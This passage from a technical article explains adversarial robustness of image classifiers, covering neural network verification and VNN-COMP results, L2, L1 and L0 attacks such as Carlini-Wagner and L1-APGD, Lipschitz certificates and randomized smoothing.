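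s · u ≤ ReLU(u) ≤ h(u − l) / (h − l), for any slope s from 0 to 1.

With l = −0.2 and h = 0.2, the upper line is 0.5u + 0.1. Both ReLUs enter the margin with a minus sign, so the verifier replaces each by its upper line:

margin ≥ 0.3 − [0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 0.1] − [0.5(x₂ − x₁) + 0.1] = 0.1.

The terms in x₁ and x₂ cancel, and the property holds. The bound equals the margin that PGD reached, so the minimum margin is exactly 0.1.

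The other remedy is to split the problem into cases, which is the "branch" in branch and bound. If x₁ ≥ x₂, the second ReLU returns 0, the first returns at most 0.2, and plain intervals give a margin of at least 0.1. The case x₁ ≤ x₂ is symmetric. The two cases cover the whole box, so one split is enough to replace the "unknown" result with a proof, even without linear bounds.

Harder networks need both techniques. Change the margin to

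margin(x) = 0.25 − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1).

Both ReLU inputs again range from −0.2 to 0.2. Intervals give a lower limit of −0.15, and linear bounds give −0.05, so neither proves the property. The verifier splits on the sign of x₁ − x₂:

- If x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0, the first ReLU is off, and the margin is at least 0.25 − 0.2 = 0.05. This case needs no further work.
- If x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0, the first ReLU returns x₁ − x₂ exactly, but the upper line for the second still gives only −0.05. The verifier splits again, on the sign of x₁ + x₂ − 1. With the second ReLU off, the margin is 0.25 − (x₁ − x₂), which is at least 0.05. With it on, the margin is 1.25 − 2x₁, which is also at least 0.05.

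Three cases are enough here, although two ReLUs could generate four, because the verifier split only where the bound was too low. A ReLU never needs a split if its input stays on one side of zero over the whole box. Increasing the budget ε widens every interval, so fewer ReLUs meet this condition and the number of cases can rise steeply.

The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, combines these ideas and runs many cases in parallel on a graphics processor. α stands for the free slopes s, which the program tunes to raise the lower limit on the margin. β stands for multipliers that bring the conditions of each case, such as x₁ ≥ x₂, into the linear bounds.

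### Why no verifier is fast on every network

Deciding whether an L-infinity box contains a counterexample is NP-complete for ReLU networks, which is the counterpart of Wurm's co-NP-completeness result from the previous section. A fast method for this problem would therefore give a fast method for every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

This follows from a translation. The satisfiability problem, SAT, asks whether some choice of true and false for a set of variables makes every clause in a list true, where a clause looks like "a or b or not c". Turn each variable into a network input between 0 and 1, which is an L-infinity box of radius 0.5 around (0.5, …, 0.5). Then build the margin from two kinds of term:

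- For the clause "a or b or not c", add ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c)). With inputs of 0 and 1, this equals 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true.
- For each input xᵢ, add xᵢ − ReLU(2xᵢ − 1). This is zero at 0 and at 1 and positive in between, which penalizes half-true values.

The margin is never negative, and it reaches zero only where the inputs encode a solution to the clauses. Proving that it stays above zero therefore proves that the clauses have no solution. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would also be a fast solver for SAT. Computer scientists have sought such a solver for decades, and most believe it is impossible.

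The theorem concerns the worst case as networks grow, so it doesn't imply that any particular network is hard to verify. Manino built 100 networks from SAT formulas in a similar way for VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verifiers. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that three tools settled all 100 correctly. The formulas had at most 100 variables, which is small for modern SAT solvers. The competition also includes ACAS Xu, a set of 186 questions about 45 small networks for aircraft collision avoidance. The first attempts at these took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2025, three tools settled all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds per question.

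The theorem also does not prevent attacks from finding counterexamples quickly or incomplete verifiers from finding proofs, but it does mean better engineering is unlikely to eliminate timeouts. The difficulty of a proof can also depend on how the network is written. The tool Relusplitter makes the proof harder by rewriting a network into an equivalent one with more ReLUs that may be on or off within the box. α,β-CROWN settled 77.7% of a set of 220 original and rewritten problems.

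### What verifiers settled in 2025 and 2026

Eight teams entered VNN-COMP 2025, and one withdrew during the evaluation. The organizers ran the tools on rented machines of equal cost, on 16 benchmarks in a regular track and 9 in an extended track. A correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points, a wrong answer lost 150, and a timeout carried no penalty. α,β-CROWN won, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT.

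Most of the benchmarks confine the inputs to a box, but many concern other properties, such as whether predicted power flows respect the limits of a grid. Six ask directly whether an image classifier keeps its label in a box around a test image. For these, α,β-CROWN had the following results:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Input entries | Problems | Proved | Counterexample found | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
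| CORA (digits, house numbers, photos) | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 180 | 22 | 131 | 85.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 100 | 29 | 64.5% |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 137 | 38 | 87.5% |
| Vision transformers on CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 125 | 0 | 62.5% |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.7 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 45 | 0 | 43 | 95.6% |
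| VGGNet16 on ImageNet | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 | 17 | 1 | 100% |

The first three belong to the regular track, which α,β-CROWN won. It settled 2,575 of the 2,699 problems across the track's 16 benchmarks, and 123 of the 124 it left open came from these three.

The designers selected the problems, so the shares do not estimate how many test images are robust. For CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, they removed images that a simple linear-bound method could prove robust. For the vision transformers, which use the attention mechanism common in language models, they set ε to 1/255 and also removed every image that PGD could break in 100 steps from 1,000 starting points, which explains the zero in the table. A high share can also consist almost entirely of counterexamples, as with the traffic signs, where the tool found 43 counterexamples and no proofs.

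The number of inputs that may vary often matters more to how hard a network is to verify than the number of parameters. VGGNet16 has 138 million parameters, but its problems range from changes to a single pixel to changes to all 150,528 values, and a box with one free pixel is easy to cover. Three tools settled every problem for a set of image generators with up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs. With so few inputs, a verifier can cut the box into small pieces and bound each one. For CIFAR-10, by contrast, cutting every side of the box in half once would give 2³⁰⁷² pieces.

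*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger field in July 2026, with 13 tools, 24 regular benchmarks and 6 extended ones. α,β-CROWN won again, with vibecheck second and PyRAT third. The vibecheck developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool.

One new benchmark consists of networks that Kaulen trained specifically to make proofs easier. He ran α,β-CROWN on all 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Four of the six networks use CIFAR-10:

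| Budget | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |

At 8/255 there is little uncertainty about the narrower network's robust accuracy, which would be at most 36.83% even if every image that timed out were robust. At 2/255 the wide network has better clean accuracy than the narrow one but lower certified accuracy, and the 14.33% of images that timed out could account for the whole difference in certified accuracy. Kaulen argues that better training has limited practical value if nobody can establish the resulting guarantees with a reasonable amount of computation.

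The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison has 75.28% robust accuracy at the same budget of 8/255, about twice the certified accuracy here. Some of that difference could disappear under a stronger attack, but much of it comes from the training. A network that is easy to verify currently labels 57% of clean images correctly, compared with 93.6% for the model tested with AutoAttack.

### Real numbers and floating-point execution

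The bounds in the worked examples assume exact arithmetic. Computers usually run neural networks with 32-bit floating-point numbers, which hold about seven significant digits. They round after every operation, so the order of operations can affect the result. For example, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 equals 1, but 32-bit arithmetic gives 0 if the 1 is added before the subtraction and 1 if it is added after. Different processors add up the terms of a layer in different orders, so the same network can return slightly different scores for the same image on two machines.

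A proof about the exact network may therefore not cover the program that runs in a car, and a counterexample found on one machine may get the correct label on another. The verifier rounds too, so its lower limit on the margin can be slightly too high unless it rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up. PyRAT's developers report that the tool is sound for floating-point arithmetic when it runs on an ordinary processor.

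Rounding errors are typically tiny compared with a proved margin of 0.1. But a branch-and-bound tool can stop as soon as the lower limit exceeds zero, so some proofs may rest on a margin smaller than the error. A user can guard against this by requiring the lower limit to exceed a bound on the rounding error, though the tool will then fail to prove some true properties.

The problem surfaced in the 2025 competition. The organizers replayed each counterexample on their own machines and found that some of them no longer violated the property. They published two sets of scores, one exact and one that accepted a violation within a tolerance of one millionth. The number of answers they counted as incorrect or unsupported rose sharply with the tolerance:

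| Tool | Exact scoring | With tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |

Rounding does not explain all of these errors. SobolBox bases its "proofs" on sampling, a method its developer describes as unsound. On CIFAR-100, NNV claimed 190 proofs for 200 problems, although α,β-CROWN had found counterexamples to 29, so at least 19 of NNV's claims conflicted with a counterexample. NNV still placed first on the benchmark under exact scoring, but fell to last when the tolerance was applied. For large networks, one of NNV's methods is statistical and offers only probabilistic guarantees.

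The SoundnessBench benchmark exposed more false proofs. In 2025 it had 50 problems, each with a counterexample designed to be hard for attacks such as PGD to find. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples, but NeuralSAT reported 12 false proofs and CORA reported 18. Exact scoring penalized none of these proofs, because it counted a proof as wrong only if another tool supplied a counterexample that survived the replay.

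Ladner and colleagues explain that a tolerance also has a drawback, because it changes the property being checked. If the original property holds by a very small margin, one tool can prove it while another finds a "counterexample" to the relaxed version, and both would be right. In 2026 the organizers therefore required the input to lie exactly within the allowed set and computed the output in one fixed software environment. A counterexample that missed the output condition by no more than 0.0001 still earned full points for the tool that found it, but no longer counted as evidence against another tool's proof. The fixed environment makes borderline verdicts reproducible within the competition, though they can still change on a different machine.

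## The L2 and L1 budgets: limiting the total change

Under L2 and L1, all entries share one budget, so a large change to one entry leaves less for the others. Under L2 the squares of the changes add up, so one large change uses more of the budget than many small changes with the same sum. Under L1 each unit of change uses the same amount of the budget wherever it falls.

### The L2 ball

The L2 ball contains every image within a straight-line distance ε of the original. Researchers usually set ε to 0.5 on CIFAR-10, with pixel values from 0 to 1. An attacker could use the whole budget to change a single colour value by half its range, or spread it evenly over all 3,072 colour values and change each by 0.009, a little over 2/255.

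Neither this L2 ball nor the usual L-infinity box of 8/255 contains the other. Changing every colour value by 8/255 gives an L2 length of 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget. Changing a single colour value by 0.5 stays within the L2 budget but is about sixteen times the L-infinity budget. A network that is robust under one budget may therefore fail under the other.

To search the L2 ball with PGD, the attacker steps along the gradient itself instead of along the signs of its entries. If the perturbation grows longer than ε, the attacker shrinks it back to length ε.

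### The Carlini-Wagner attack and its predecessor

The first adversarial examples for deep networks came from an L2 search. Szegedy and colleagues took an image x and a wrong label l and looked for the smallest perturbation r that solves this problem:

minimise ‖r‖₂, such that the network labels x + r as l and every entry of x + r lies between 0 and 1.

There is no budget here. The search returns a distance, and the attack succeeds for every budget at least that large.

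The condition on the label is hard for an optimiser to handle, because the label jumps from one class to another and doesn't indicate which way to move. Szegedy and colleagues replaced it with a penalty. They minimised c × (size of r) + loss, where the loss falls as the network gives l more probability. They tried different values of the weight c, because too large a value makes the perturbation too small to change the label, while too small a value makes it larger than necessary. This method would find the true minimum if the loss were convex, meaning that any local minimum is also the global one. A neural network's loss is not convex, so the distance the method finds may be too large.

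According to Goodfellow and colleagues, Szegedy and colleagues also found that an image altered to fool one network often fools others, even those with a different architecture or trained on different images. An attacker can therefore create adversarial examples using their own network and use them against one they cannot inspect.

Carlini and Wagner kept the weighted sum and rebuilt its parts. Their attack solves

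minimise D(x, x + δ) + c · f(x + δ),

where D is the L0, L2 or L-infinity distance and f measures how far the image is from receiving the target label t:

f(x′) = max(highest score of any other class − score of t, 0).

This f uses the raw scores, before softmax, and reaches zero once no other class scores higher than t. Carlini and Wagner tested seven candidates for f on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the best gave perturbations about three times smaller than the worst. The worst was cross-entropy, the loss that most earlier attacks had used. Because of softmax, the target's probability near the original image is so close to zero that the gradient is only about 2⁻²⁰, while the gradient at the adversarial example is about 1/2. A weight c large enough to start the search is so large by the end that the distance term has almost no effect.

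To keep each pixel value in the new image between 0 and 1, Carlini and Wagner write it as (tanh(w) + 1)/2 and search over w. This works because tanh always lies between −1 and 1. They use binary search to look for the smallest c at which the attack succeeds.

Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack works with ordinary gradient descent, but their L0 and L-infinity attacks need workarounds. The L0 distance has no useful gradient, because each pixel's contribution jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as the pixel changes. The L0 attack runs the L2 attack, permanently restores the pixel whose change contributed least, and repeats until the L2 attack fails. The L-infinity distance depends only on the largest entry of the perturbation, so gradient descent shrinks that entry while another grows. The L-infinity attack instead penalises every entry above a threshold and lowers the threshold by 10% each time all entries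 fall below it.

The attack found an adversarial example for every image in their tests. The table gives the average distance when they picked the target label at random:

| Distance | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Distilled MNIST | Distilled CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 (pixels) | 16 | 13 | 410 | 19 | 15 |
| L2 | 1.76 | 0.33 | 0.96 | 2.2 | 0.60 |
| L-infinity | 0.16 | 0.013 | 0.006 | 0.18 | 0.023 |

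On the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the average L2 distance was 0.33, well within the usual budget of 0.5, even though the attacker had to reach a specific wrong label. When the attacker could choose the easiest wrong label, the average fell to 0.17. DeepFool, an earlier L2 attack, needed 0.85.

The last two columns concern defensive distillation, which Carlini and Wagner broke. It did move adversarial examples somewhat further from the original inputs, but most of its apparent strength came from an unintended rounding effect. Distillation made the raw scores about 100 times larger, so softmax returned values so close to 0 and 1 that their gradients rounded to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. Attacks that relied on those gradients could not make progress. Carlini and Wagner used the raw scores, whose gradients did not round to zero.

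Carlini and Wagner's method is slow, however. In *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks*, Rony, Granger and colleagues (2020) point out that the best value of the weight c can differ by orders of magnitude between images and between networks, so each image needs its own search. Their attack, ALMA, adjusts the weight at every step instead of starting over with each new value. They also note that EAD, a well-known L1 attack, builds on Carlini and Wagner's work.

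### The Lipschitz certificate

These attacks give upper limits on the distance to the nearest adversarial example, while a certificate gives a lower limit, a radius within which no adversarial example exists. Two popular methods produce an L2 certificate without running a verifier. The one that needs less computation uses the Lipschitz constant.

A network has Lipschitz constant L if its score vector moves at most L times as far as its input. This bounds the margin too. To close the margin while moving the score vector as little as possible, an attacker lowers the top score and raises the runner-up by the same amount a. The score vector then moves by √(a² + a²) = √2 · a, and the margin shrinks by 2a, which is √2 times as much. A perturbation of length d moves the score vector by at most L · d, so it shrinks the margin by at most √2 · L · d. The label therefore cannot change if d is below

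radius = margin / (√2 · L).

The cat photo has scores of 4.1 for "cat" and 3.6 for "dog", a margin of 0.5. The radius is 0.35 with L = 1 and 0.0035 with L = 100, the latter being less than one step of a single colour value. To certify the usual budget of 0.5 with L = 1, the network needs a margin of at least 0.71.

*Lipschitz Thinking*, an October 2026 tutorial by Brau, Piras and colleagues, compares two networks on one CIFAR-10 image to show why the margin alone is not evidence of robustness. ResNet-56, an ordinary network, had a margin of 10.2, but the margin fell to zero at a distance of only about 0.07. A network with L = 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same image.

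L is hard to compute exactly, but an upper bound is easy to compute. Each layer's weight matrix has a largest stretching factor, called its spectral norm, and a ReLU never increases distances. Multiplying the spectral norms of all the layers therefore gives an upper bound on L for the whole network. For an ordinary network this bound is usually enormous. Ten layers with a spectral norm of 2 give a bound of 1,024, even though the direction one layer stretches most is rarely the one the next layer stretches most.

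Engineers therefore build networks in which no layer increases the distance between inputs, so that the product is at most 1. One approach adds a training penalty that pushes each weight matrix towards an orthogonal matrix, which preserves all lengths. The penalty makes the matrix only approximately orthogonal, so L = 1 may not hold exactly. Most designs instead compute the weights from unrestricted parameters with a formula that always gives a permitted matrix. The simplest such formula divides a matrix by its spectral norm. A few recent designs start from orthogonal matrices and change the optimiser so that the matrices stay orthogonal after every training step.

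With L fixed at 1, only a larger margin can increase the radius, and ordinary training doesn't make margins large enough. So engineers add a term to the loss that penalises any margin below √2 · ε, where ε is the budget they want to certify. A related method, GloRo, adds a "don't know" class whose score equals the runner-up's score plus √2 · L · ε. If a real class outscores "don't know", the image is certified at ε.

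The same L holds across the whole input space, so computing the radius for a new image takes only one run of the network. The guarantee covers every perturbation within that radius and requires no sampling. As with the misclassified stop sign, a large radius doesn't mean that the label is correct.

The radius is also only as accurate as the computed L. The common way to estimate a spectral norm approaches the true value from below, so stopping early gives an L that is too small and a radius that is too large. Tobler, Syeda and Murray found exploitable errors in GloRo's reference code while formally verifying a similar program. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although attacks produced adversarial examples within that distance.

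The method also does not suit every network. Attention layers, the core of transformers, have no finite Lipschitz constant, because the weights that multiply the input also depend on it. Researchers have designed substitutes, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, the older standard design for images.

### Randomized smoothing

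Randomized smoothing works with any classifier, including a transformer, because it uses only the classifier's labels. The user makes many copies of the image, adds random Gaussian noise to each, labels them with the original network (the base classifier), and returns the most common label. This voting procedure is called the smoothed classifier, and the certificate applies to it.

Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise on each entry, pA the probability that a noisy copy gets the top label, and pB the probability of the runner-up. The certified L2 radius, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proposed in 2019, is

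radius = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, 90% of a bell curve lies below the point 1.28 standard deviations above its mean, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) = −1.28. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

Brau and colleagues show that this is a Lipschitz certificate. For any base classifier, moving the image by a distance d changes Φ⁻¹(pA) and Φ⁻¹(pB) by at most d/σ each, so the gap between them shrinks by at most 2d/σ. The gap here is 2.56, so closing it takes a distance of at least 0.64.

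Nobody could prove a larger radius from these votes alone. Suppose the base classifier's two classes meet at a flat boundary 0.64 away from the image. That distance is 1.28 standard deviations of the noise, so 10% of the noisy copies land on the far side and the vote is 90 to 10. If an attacker moves the image 0.64 straight towards the boundary, the vote becomes a tie.

The certificate covers only the smoothed classifier, not the base network. The base network may have an adversarial example at a distance of 0.01 from an image, even if the smoothed classifier correctly labels every input within 0.64 of that image. An engineer who certifies the smoothed classifier but deploys the base network for speed has no guarantee.

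The certificate also holds only with a stated probability. No formula gives pA and pB for a real network, so the program estimates them from a sample of votes and replaces pA with a lower limit that holds with, for example, 99.9% confidence. The chance that an unlucky sample produces a false radius is then at most 1 in 1,000. This risk comes only from the sampling. If the limit on pA is correct, no perturbation within the radius changes the smoothed label.

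The number of samples also limits the radius. Even if all 1,000 noisy copies get the same label, the program can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that pA is at least 0.9931. With σ = 0.5 and pB set to its largest possible value, 1 − pA, the radius is then 1.23. A unanimous vote of 100,000 copies would raise it to 1.91 but would take a hundred times as much computation.

More noise gives a larger radius for the same vote, but the correct class is less likely to win that vote. At σ = 0.5, typical noise on a CIFAR-10 image has an L2 length of about 28, more than forty times the certified radius of 0.64. The base classifier has to recognise pictures that are mostly noise, so engineers usually train it on noisy images.

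### What raises certified accuracy

For a Lipschitz network, certified accuracy at a budget ε is the share of test images that the network labels correctly with a margin above √2 · L · ε. Brau and colleagues do not rank the published designs by certified accuracy, because the best choice depends on the available memory and computing power and on the ε that the user wants to certify. A design that certifies the most images at a small ε may not do so at a large one. Loss function settings that favour a large ε also reduce clean accuracy.

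More training data raises certified accuracy across the designs. Adding pictures from an image generator has raised it by up to 8 percentage points. Prach and Lampert found that doubling the training set on CIFAR-10 adds about 5% to certified accuracy. Each further gain of that size requires doubling the data again, so Brau and colleagues doubt that this can continue indefinitely.

Robust accuracy measured by attacks remains much easier to raise than certified accuracy. Brau and colleagues cite 74% as the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, without stating the norm or budget, and note that nobody has certified it. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74% by adversarial training on 300 million generated images. They project a ceiling near 90%, which would require about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, a billion times as many as the 74% model used.

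### The L1 diamond and the pixel range

The best L1 attack on a linear classifier lies at a corner of the L1 diamond, where the whole budget goes into one entry. L1 attacks on real networks also tend to change only a few entries of the image.

The usual L1 budget on CIFAR-10 is 12, which is enough to change each of the 3,072 colour values by almost exactly 1/255. An attack can't use the corners of the L1 ball, where a single value changes by 12, because colour values run only from 0 to 1. Each value can therefore change by at most 1, and a perturbation that uses the whole budget must change at least 12 values. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Mind the Box*, built their attack around this limit, searching only the part of the L1 ball that lies inside the box of valid images.

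An L1 attack with a budget of 12 usually has to change more than 12 entries to use the whole budget, because few colour values can move the full distance of 1. A value of 0.7, for example, can rise by only 0.3. Croce and Hein proved that the best single step changes entries in order of gradient size, largest first, and moves each one to the end of its range until the budget runs out. For images with random pixel values, this step changes about 25 entries on average.

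The pixel range also matters when an attack steps outside the allowed set and has to return to it. Earlier L1 versions of PGD first moved the perturbation to the nearest point of the diamond and then clipped the pixels to the valid range. This always gives an allowed image, but it can waste most of the budget. Take an image with four entries, (0.9, 0.2, 0.5, 0.4), a budget of 0.6, and a proposed perturbation of (0.8, −0.3, 0.4, 0):

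| Method | Perturbation | Budget used |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest point of the diamond | (0.5, 0, 0.1, 0) | 0.6, but the first entry becomes 1.4 |
| The same, then clipped | (0.1, 0, 0.1, 0) | 0.2 |
| Nearest point of the cut diamond | (0.1, −0.2, 0.3, 0) | 0.6 |

The older method gives most of the budget to the first entry, which can rise by only 0.1, and clipping then discards the excess. The exact method gives the excess to entries that still have room. Croce and Hein proved that the older method never uses more of the budget than the exact one and, under mild conditions, uses strictly less. In simulations with steps that changed fewer than 50 entries, the older method produced points far inside the diamond, so large parts of the allowed set were hard for the attack to reach. The exact method takes about as long to compute as the older one.

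Their attack, L1-APGD, combines the exact method with automatic settings. It first changes a fifth of all entries at once to make quick progress, then changes fewer as the best perturbation found so far becomes sparser. It also searches within three times the budget, then twice the budget, before searching within the actual budget, because the strongest perturbations lie on thin faces of the allowed set that a direct search takes many steps to find.

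### How much earlier L1 attacks missed

Croce and Hein compared L1-APGD with SLIDE, the best-known earlier L1 version of PGD, on 12 CIFAR-10 networks. With 100 steps each, L1-APGD gave lower robust accuracy on 11 of the networks, by 1.4 to 11.7 percentage points. Not all of the difference comes from accounting for the pixel range, since L1-APGD also adapts its settings.

The exception was a defence that hides its gradients. SLIDE left it with 33.3% robust accuracy and L1-APGD with 41.4%, but a random search that uses no gradients brought it down to 20.2%. Croce and Hein therefore combined L1-APGD with this search and a further attack into an L1 version of AutoAttack, and re-tested published defences at a budget of 12:

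| Defence | Clean accuracy | Reported robust accuracy | L1 AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madaan and colleagues | 82.0% | 55.0% | 51.9% |
| Maini and colleagues, averaged losses | 84.6% | 54.0% | 46.8% |
| Maini and colleagues, combined steepest descent | 82.1% | 53.0% | 46.5% |
| Xu and Yang | 83.8% | 59.6% | 7.6% |
| Kim and colleagues | 81.9% | 81.2% | 15.1% |

The first three networks were trained against L1 and other attacks, and their figures drop by a few points. The last two were trained only against L-infinity attacks, and nearly all of their reported L1 robustness disappears. Croce and Hein had to retrain the last network from its published code, so it may differ from the original. Each figure is based on 1,000 test images.

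Weak attacks had also made L1 adversarial training look impossible. Maini and colleagues found that a network trained only against L1 PGD was less than 8% robust at a budget of 12. The network had learned to resist only the particular examples it saw in training, a failure called catastrophic overfitting. Croce and Hein trained with L1-APGD instead and obtained 87.1% clean accuracy and 60.3% robust accuracy. They suspect that the older attack always changes a similar number of entries, so training never covers the rest of the allowed set, but they say they have no final explanation.

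Their network may also be slightly overfitted to their own attack. Five other attacks together reduced its robust accuracy to 59.7%, a little below the figure from L1 AutoAttack.

### Whether L1 attacks need large changes

L1 attacks tend to make a few large changes, but they may not need to. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat tested this in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (October 2026). They kept the L1 budget and added a cap on how much any single entry can change, which they tightened in steps from 64/255 to 2/255. For example, with a budget of 4 and a cap of 16/255, an attack that uses the whole budget must change at least 64 entries, while without the cap it could change as few as 4.

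They ran L1-APGD, SLIDE and a third attack called FMN on six combinations of dataset and ordinary network, for 18 settings in all. The budget was 4 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 20 on ImageNet. For each setting they looked for the tightest cap at which the attack kept at least 95% of its uncapped success rate. Some examples with L1-APGD:

| Dataset | Network | Tightest cap | Success without cap | Success with cap |
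|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 16/255 | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-28-10 | 2/255 | 97.4% | 98.3% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 4/255 | 89.0% | 85.0% |
| ImageNet | ViT-B/16 (a transformer) | 4/255 | 63.5% | 67.3% |

In all 18 settings, a cap of 32/255 or tighter was enough. At the chosen caps, the largest change to any entry fell by a median of 80%. The effective number of changed entries, a measure that gives less weight to entries that barely move, nearly tripled. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, with a budget of 20 and a cap of 4/255, an attack that uses its full budget must change at least 1,275 colour values, and it still succeeds on 85% of the images.

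In two rows, the attack succeeds more often with the cap than without it. Every capped perturbation is also allowed without the cap, so the uncapped attack must have missed some successful perturbations. Shirian and colleagues checked this on 700 ImageNet images by running L1-APGD five times. The advantage of a loose cap over no cap shrank from 4 percentage points to 2, so at least part of it came from too short a search. The 95% rule has the same weakness, because it compares each capped attack with an imperfect uncapped one.

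They also checked that the capped attacks weren't just changing the image less. On CIFAR-10 they reran the uncapped attack with the same total change that each capped perturbation had used. The median largest change was 0.306 without the cap and 0.063 with it, so the cap had spread the same total over more entries. The cap has to apply during the search. When the researchers ran FMN without a cap and cut down the large changes afterwards, its success rate was 3.8%, compared with about 92% when it searched within the cap.

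Results varied among adversarially trained networks. On Croce and Hein's L1-trained network, L1-APGD worked under a cap of 32/255. On networks trained against L-infinity attacks, it needed large changes and missed the 95% mark under every cap. A likely reason is that these networks had learned to resist small changes to every entry. SLIDE kept its success on one of these networks even at 4/255, but it succeeded on only 6% of the images there, compared with 21% for L1-APGD. This result is therefore weak evidence of how robust the network is.

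Attacks on ordinary networks, then, tend to make a few large changes but don't seem to need them to succeed. The CIFAR budget of 4 is a third of the usual 12, and these networks were easy to fool, so most attacks may not have needed the whole budget. Spreading out the change also made the altered ImageNet images more similar to the originals on two learned measures of visual similarity, but nobody tested whether it made the change less visible to people.

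### Proving L1 robustness

The Lipschitz certificate has an L1 version. If the L1 change in the scores is at most L times the L1 change in the input, the certified radius is margin / L. The √2 in the L2 version is not needed because the margin can shrink by at most the combined size of the changes to the top score and the runner-up, and the L1 change in the scores includes both.

An L2 certificate also covers the L1 ball of the same radius. A radius of 0.64 is much smaller than the usual L1 budget of 12, but the pixel range lowers the L2 radius needed to cover that budget. When no entry can change by more than 1, the square of each change is no larger than the size of the change. The squares in a perturbation of L1 size 12 therefore sum to at most 12, so an L2 radius of √12 ≈ 3.46 is enough to cover the whole L1 budget.

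This radius is still demanding. A network with L = 1 would need a margin of 4.9, seven times what the usual L2 budget requires. A smoothed classifier with σ = 1 would need its top label to get about 99.97% of the votes, with twice as much noise as in the earlier example.

Smoothing can also target L1 directly by replacing Gaussian noise with Laplace noise, whose density at a value z is proportional to e^(−|z|/b) for a chosen scale b. Moving the image by an L1 distance d changes the probability of any label by a factor of at most e^(d/b). The top label therefore keeps its lead as long as d is below (b/2) · ln(pA/pB). With b = 0.5 and a vote of 90 to 10, this radius is 0.55. A more careful calculation gives a somewhat larger radius, but one still far below 12.

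## The L0 budget: limiting how many pixels change

An L0 budget of k lets an attacker change at most k pixels, each to any valid value. Turning a black pixel white or bright red uses only one unit of the budget, so the altered picture may contain a few visibly odd dots. *Sparse-PGD* (Zhong and Liu, 2024) gives broken pixels on an LED screen and stickers on road signs as physical examples. Stickers are a loose fit, because a sticker covers neighbouring pixels, while an L0 attacker can pick pixels anywhere in the image.

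The attacker has to decide which pixels to change and what values to give them. Choosing the pixels is harder, because the gradient describes the effect of tiny changes to all the pixels, while the attacker needs to know the effect of large changes to a few. Once the pixels are chosen, each can take any value in its range, regardless of how much the others change.

### How attacks choose the pixels

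Papernot and colleagues built an early sparse attack, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015). The attacker picks a wrong label as the target and computes how fast each class's score changes as each input entry increases. According to *Adversarial Examples* (2018), a survey of the field, each entry then gets this saliency value:

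saliency = (rate for the target class) × |sum of the rates for all other classes|.

An input entry's saliency is zero if increasing the entry would lower the target's score or raise the total of the other scores. If increasing an entry changes the target's score at a rate of 2 and the total of the others at a rate of −3, its saliency is 2 × 3 = 6. An entry with rates of 4 and +1 has a saliency of 0, even though it raises the target's score faster. The attack uses the saliencies to choose which entries to change, then recomputes the saliencies and repeats. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports that JSMA succeeded 97% of the time while changing 4.02% of the input entries, or about 32 pixels in an MNIST image, but ran very slowly.

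Changing one pixel is sometimes enough to make a network mislabel an image. In *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) searched for such changes using differential evolution, which keeps a pool of candidate solutions, combines them into new ones and retains whichever score better. Each candidate is a pixel's position and its new colour. The method needs only the network's output, not its gradients. It found a successful change for 68.36% of CIFAR-10 test images and 16.04% of ImageNet test images. The networks' average confidence in the wrong label was 73% on CIFAR-10 but only 23% on ImageNet.

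Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) also avoided gradients in *Sparse-RS*, a random search that repeatedly tries random changes to its current solution and keeps those that help. They report that it beat every other L0 attack on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, including white-box attacks, which have access to the network's gradients. An attacker with gradients can always run a random search instead, so this result means that the white-box attacks of the time made poor use of the gradients.

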